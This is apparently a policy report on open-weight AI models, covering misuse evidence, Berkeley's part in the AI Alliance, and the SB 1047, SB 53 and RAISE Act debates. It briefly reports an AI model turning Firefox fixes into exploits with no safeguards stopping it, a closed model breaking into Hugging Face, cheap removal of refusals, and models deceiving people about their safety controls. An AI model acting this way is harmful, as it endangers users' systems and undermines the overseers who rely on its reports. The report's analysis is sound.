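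There are far fewer documented cases of real misuse for language models. Harris cites an FBI report that criminals were using open models to write malware. The most striking recent evidence comes from an experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which examined the days between Mozilla publishing a security fix for Firefox and users receiving it. GLM 5.3 had up to 48 hours to work out the flaw from the fix and build an attack. No provider's safeguards blocked it, and it succeeded against all six Firefox versions tested, at a cost of about $1,000 in computing each. Opening the attacker's web page would have been enough to expose files on a user's computer.

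The $1,000 is a little misleading, since the team spent a total of more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of building a realistic test environment. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the team spent about as much. The team reported the additional flaw that its latest attacks relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in October. The team makes no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

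Even with those caveats, the experiment weakens the 2024 conclusion that open models added little to this risk. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep the better tools, but in this case a fix the defenders had published made the attack possible. The experiment doesn't settle how open models compare with closed ones, because the team described its task as a security exercise, which the developer of a closed model might also have found hard to tell from legitimate work.

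Tse and colleagues note that developers can't observe how people use released weights or trace an attack back to them, so we should expect to hear about only some of the misuse. A lack of reports therefore doesn't prove either that released models are safe or that attacks are going undetected. Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent every serious incident either, since a closed OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July.

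### Models from other countries

The other main reply to Harris is that American rules don't bind developers in other countries. Mozilla's Krikorian argues that a company can revoke access only from its own customers, and that the people critics worry about were never customers. About two million open models are already on Hugging Face, and most of the leading developers of open models are outside U.S. jurisdiction. A similar argument published in Lawfare is that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on stronger cybersecurity.

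Krikorian overstates the first point, since some attackers use closed services. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which otherwise defends open models, accepts that restricted access and filters measurably reduce risk for OpenAI and Anthropic. The point about foreign developers is stronger. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one. If Amazon had withheld Ergo, an attacker could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. An American model could still be the best available for a particular harmful task, but a ban on American releases alone would probably do little to protect people.

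Harris anticipated this reply and compared the problem to nuclear weapons. He argued that most criminal and terrorist groups can't train a powerful model, so keeping such models in as few hands as possible is worthwhile even if a few governments have their own. He wanted countries to cooperate and eventually agree on a treaty. The comparison is less convincing now than it was in 2023, because several Chinese companies give away models close to the frontier, and a group that can't train a model can download one of theirs.

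A treaty may be more realistic than it sounds. Tse and colleagues wrote their November 2026 framework jointly for Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety group. They accept that nobody can close an open model again and that users can strip out its safeguards, and they conclude that developers should set stricter warning levels for open releases than for closed ones. The framework is voluntary, and Z.ai had released GLM 5.3 three months earlier, so this is weak evidence of how the company will behave. But a leading Chinese developer now shares much of the critics' analysis. Mozilla reported in September that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it.

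### What would change minds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, does not side wholly with either camp. It finds that open models' safeguards are easier to remove and that the gap with closed models has narrowed. It also accepts, as Tse and colleagues note, that the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the added risk. Overall, it concludes that current methods of managing AI risk are improving but insufficient.

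Defenders of open models often say that society can stop the harm at a later stage, for example when a laboratory orders dangerous DNA or a bank processes a payment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence that such measures work against AI-related threats. Harris wants many of the same measures, but he wanted them in place before releases resumed.

Evidence of durable safeguards should persuade critics most. If independent testers spent heavily on retraining a model and still couldn't restore a dangerous ability, Harris's own standard would favour releasing it. Critics should also be less opposed if software makers began fixing flaws before an open model could exploit them, since that would remove much of the danger that the Firefox experiment revealed.

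The defenders' case would be weaker if a confirmed attack caused serious damage, depended on an open model, and was one that a closed developer's monitoring could have caught. AI Frontiers asks for confident evidence of that sort before governments restrict anything. Proof that Chinese developers would hold back dangerous models if American developers did would also undercut the argument that American restraint is pointless.

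None of these findings would settle the whole disagreement, because part of it is about who has to prove their case. AI Frontiers would permit powerful open models by default, but might accept a rule that developers obtain an outside evaluation, share the results with a body such as CAISI or AISI, and record their reasons for releasing. Harris also wants outside evaluation, but he would let a regulator block the release and require the developer to show that the model is safe.

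## What Berkeley and its researchers did after joining

### Berkeley's part in the Alliance

There is almost no public record of what the college has done in the AI Alliance since the launch. No joint project, event, grant or working-group member from CDSS has come to light. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's leadership page named two members of its 20-organisation steering committee, who worked for ServiceNow and Aitomatic. The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, submitted in May 2025, listed five open models that the coalition promotes. It credited none of them to Berkeley, while IBM contributed to three.

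Ion Stoica was the nearest thing to a Berkeley representative. In March 2024 he and IBM's Darío Gil gave an interview in Austin, Texas, for The Six Five's *Why the Future of AI Should be Open* (2024). Gil said in passing that Stoica had "represented Berkeley" among the universities in the Alliance, which doesn't establish that the college appointed him. Stoica said that he wore "multiple hats". Besides teaching at Berkeley, he was executive chairman of Anyscale, for which he had spoken on launch day, and of the data company Databricks.

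Berkeley researchers had been able to develop Spark, a system for processing very large amounts of data, with the resources they had. Training a new AI model takes far more data and computing power than a university owns, and Stoica hoped the Alliance would let academics take part in this work again. He considered a model truly open source only if its training data and training methods were open as well as its weights, so that anyone could look for problems and know what the model had learned from. The Alliance's list of open elements was less demanding, and Meta's Llama models did not meet his standard.

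Ray, an open-source system that spreads AI work across many computers, links Stoica's work to the Alliance more directly. Stoica helped build Ray, and the AI Alliance counted Ray's champions among its members in its launch announcement. But Anyscale, the company behind Ray, joined in its own right, so this contribution is Anyscale's, not the college's.

Gil told The Six Five that members signed no contracts and had to do all their shared work in the open. The lack of contracts would explain why no agreement with the college has surfaced. It also meant that a member would break no promise by doing nothing.

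It is unclear whether the college still belongs to the AI Alliance. In 2026 the alliance's home page still displayed Dean Chayes's launch-day sentence, under the name "Jennifer Hayes". The quotations on the page are a poor guide to current membership, because it also described Emad Mostaque as chief executive of Stability AI, a job he left in March 2024.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Because there is so little participation to examine, the 2024 fight over a California bill is a better test of whether joining the Alliance meant sharing its views. According to Fortune (2024), State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have been the first American law to require companies to test large AI models for safety.

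The final bill applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and over $100 million in computing power to train. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, their developers would have needed a safety and security plan before training began and a way to shut the model down. They would also have had to assess the model's risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and have outside auditors check their work. The bill was aimed at disasters, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It was much milder than David Evan Harris's proposal from the year before, since it did not pause open releases and its cost threshold was a thousand times higher.

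SB 1047's shutdown duty alarmed many people who used open weights, although the bill did not ban them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, opposed the bill in a commentary that was summarised in August 2024 by CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, which also opposed the bill. Li warned that programmers would hesitate to build on a program if they feared someone might delete it, and that limits on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI.

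This fear was mostly mistaken. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee pointed out that developers only had to be able to shut down models they controlled, so a downloaded model would contain no kill switch. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* lists what opponents said about the kill switch's scope among their four most significant false claims.

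Responsibility for altered models was a more serious problem. Developers had to take reasonable care that their models, including versions other people made from them, would not help cause a disaster. Brookings notes that under the May 2024 text, someone could keep altering another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. Legislators later shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a model. But people can remove a model's refusals for far less, so the original developer would still have had to plan for that.

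Under the bill, a company could have released its models' weights if it had taken reasonable care, but a company that doubted its safeguards would survive retraining would have had a reason to keep its largest models closed. Hardly any university or start-up could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would have affected them mainly through what Meta and other large companies decided to release.

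### The opponents at Berkeley

The AI Alliance publicly raised concerns about SB 1047 in May 2024 and repeated them later that year, when it said that a veto would allow a more balanced approach. It argued that the bill would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people more reliant on proprietary systems. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, by the industry group Chamber of Progress, quotes an earlier comment in which the Alliance predicted that the bill would "thwart advancements in safety and security". In its veto statement, the Alliance gave no example of a model that the bill would have kept from release.

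The Alliance wrote that statement in the name of "members of the AI Alliance", but no individual member signed it. There is no evidence that Berkeley's college helped write it, approved it or saw it beforehand. There is also no known statement on the bill by Chayes or the college.

The Berkeley computer scientists Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia did take a public position, as the first three signatories of *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, a separate open letter to Governor Newsom from September 2024. The signatories said they supported thoughtful, evidence-based regulation but that this bill would stifle open-source AI. In a personal message, Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill open-source model development, which he called "essential for AI research including work on AI safety".

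Gonzalez was right that some safety research needs the weights, but "kill" is too strong. The largest version of Llama 3.1, Meta's biggest open model at the time, took about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train, less than half the bill's threshold, so researchers would have kept the models they had. The risk was to later, larger models, and it depended on how cautiously companies interpreted "reasonable care".

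The letter lists 228 signatories, at least four of them twice. Only four gave Berkeley as their affiliation, and the fourth was Romil Bhardwaj, a doctoral student. One signatory appears as "Anthony", director of AI open innovation at IBM, which was Anthony Annunziata's job. Yann LeCun signed as a New York University professor, though he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. People close to the Alliance therefore supported the letter, but the Alliance apparently did not organise it.

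Stoica and Zaharia also had business interests in the outcome. Both had co-founded Databricks, which had released its own open-weight model, DBRX, that March. They signed the letter only as Berkeley professors, so readers might have taken their opinions as purely academic. Their business interests don't make them wrong, and Stoica had worked on open-source software for years.

More Berkeley researchers joined a statement against the bill from academics at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. According to CalChamber, they worried that companies would release fewer open models for research. They called AI risk forecasting and assessments of what models can do unscientific, and found the bill's short-term exemptions for open-weight models insufficient. They made the statement before legislators softened the bill in mid-August.

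Some opponents of SB 1047 thought it would help the big closed developers. Shivani Mitra of Nous Research, which works on open models, told Newsom that the bill was an attempt at regulatory capture by monopolies. That claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's opposition to the bill. OpenAI argued that AI rules should come from the federal government and said that businesses would leave California if the bill passed. If it had expected the bill to cripple its open competitors while doing little harm to itself, it would have had good reason to support it.

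### The supporters at Berkeley

By contrast, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig in an August 2024 letter supporting SB 1047. They considered the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

The Assembly committee defended the bill more fully, saying that its requirements were not onerous because the risk assessments broadly followed national and international guidelines and developers already claimed to carry out similar procedures. Together with the $100 million threshold, this is a good answer to Li's fears for students, who could have gone on downloading and altering the models they used. It is less reassuring for a company deciding whether to publish the weights of its next large model, which would have had to judge in advance what strangers might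 do with it.

Some people in CDSS, the college that joined the Alliance, are also concerned about AI risk. Berkeley AI Risk, a community of faculty and students, lists CDSS among the more than 40 campus units its scholars come from. Will Fithian, one of its two organisers, is in the statistics department, which is part of the college. The community asks whether people could choose not to develop autonomous, generally intelligent AI, as they did with human cloning, or could limit its spread, as they did with nuclear weapons. Someone can ask this without supporting restrictions on today's open-weight models, but the emphasis is very different from that of Chayes's launch-day remark about levelling the playing field.

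### The dean's working group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. The Alliance and the Berkeley professors had made a very different argument. Legislators who followed Newsom's reasoning might regulate more open-weight models, since many are small.

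The governor then asked Chayes, Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to lead a group that would help California develop workable rules for advanced AI. This gave the dean more visible influence over AI policy than anything her college is known to have done through the Alliance, but it was not a college project. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) stated that its work did not represent the positions of the co-leads' institutions, and the scholars who helped them also acted independently.

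*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) presented the group's conclusions on 17 June 2025. Its authors included Chayes and two other Berkeley computer scientists, Dawn Song and Joseph Gonzalez. Gonzalez had asked for the veto nine months earlier and was now helping to work out what should replace the bill. Song and the lead author, Rishi Bommasani, had both worked on the 2024 paper about marginal risk.

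The working group did not endorse any particular bill. It proposed principles for "evidence-based" legislation that would balance safety and innovation (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). It also warned that, since its March draft, evidence had grown that AI models could help novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that people might lose control of AI systems (quoted in Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*).

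In its May 2025 feedback, the AI Alliance complained that the draft discussed open source only narrowly, in a passage on transparency about model weights. It wanted the draft to recommend open-source development to address wider concerns about how society governs AI, and it noted that the European Union's AI Act gives open-source models some exemptions. It also asked for an explanation of why California needed new AI rules when officials could often apply existing laws.

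The Alliance mainly argued that risk depends on how people use a model. Summarising a restaurant menu is harmless, but summarising a patient's symptoms badly could hurt someone, even though the task is technically the same. The Alliance concluded that each participant should handle the risks it understands best, and that model developers should not have to micromanage everyone else. This approach makes sense in the medical example, because a hospital knows more about its own records than Meta does. But it does little about a criminal who uses a downloaded model to break into a network, since nobody can expect the criminal to manage that risk responsibly.

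The Alliance, which Chayes's college had joined, was therefore criticising the draft of a group that Chayes co-led. This is strong evidence that membership did not commit the dean to the Alliance's policy views. The disagreement was limited, however. The Alliance complained that the group had failed to promote open weights, but did not accuse it of wanting to restrict them.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

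Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put the working group's recommendations into law, according to his office. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and their risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed, and to report the most serious incidents to the state within 15 days. These incidents include a developer finding that a model has given deceptive information about how well its safety controls work, if the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

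SB 53 dropped the parts of SB 1047 that had most troubled open-weight developers. It has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for AI harms. Late changes cut the largest civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company can release its weights under the law if it publishes the required information. The law also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which could ease the shortage that Stoica described in Austin.

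Russell urged Newsom to sign the bill and said that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, also supported the bill, in a personal capacity. She expected the published information to help people notice signs of threats in time. Wiener's office collected these comments to promote the bill, so they don't show how opinion at Berkeley was divided.

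No statement by the AI Alliance on SB 53 has been found, and the Assembly committee does not mention the coalition. The committee names the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and lists CalChamber and two technology associations as opposed unless the bill was amended.

That silence does not imply approval, because on 10 June 2025 the Alliance's trade association wrote to New York's legislative leaders to oppose the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a bill with similar aims. In the letter, the AI Alliance (2025) said the safety and security protocols that developers would have to write were "busy work" that would do little or nothing for safety. Newman supported SB 53, which relies on much the same kind of document, because she thought the public would learn something useful from it.

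The association's strongest objection was that the RAISE Act would amount to a de facto ban on large open-source models in New York, because developers would have to prevent misuse by people they could not supervise. It expected companies to respond by forbidding New Yorkers to use their free models, which would leave local businesses to pay for closed models or use worse ones. Harris agrees that developers cannot supervise everyone who uses their models, but concludes that they should withhold the weights until they have safeguards that last. The association would rather excuse developers from responsibility for what happens after release.

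The association also complained that the amount of computing used in training is a bad measure of risk, because small models are catching up with large ones. Newsom had made a similar point about SB 1047. The complaint is fair, but it is a reason to find a better way of choosing which models to regulate, and the association didn't offer one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act in December 2025.

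The association claimed to write for the open-source AI community, "including model providers, developers, academic experts, and nonprofits". No university signed the letter. The Alliance did not announce that it had set up the association until ten days later, so Berkeley's college may not have known it existed.
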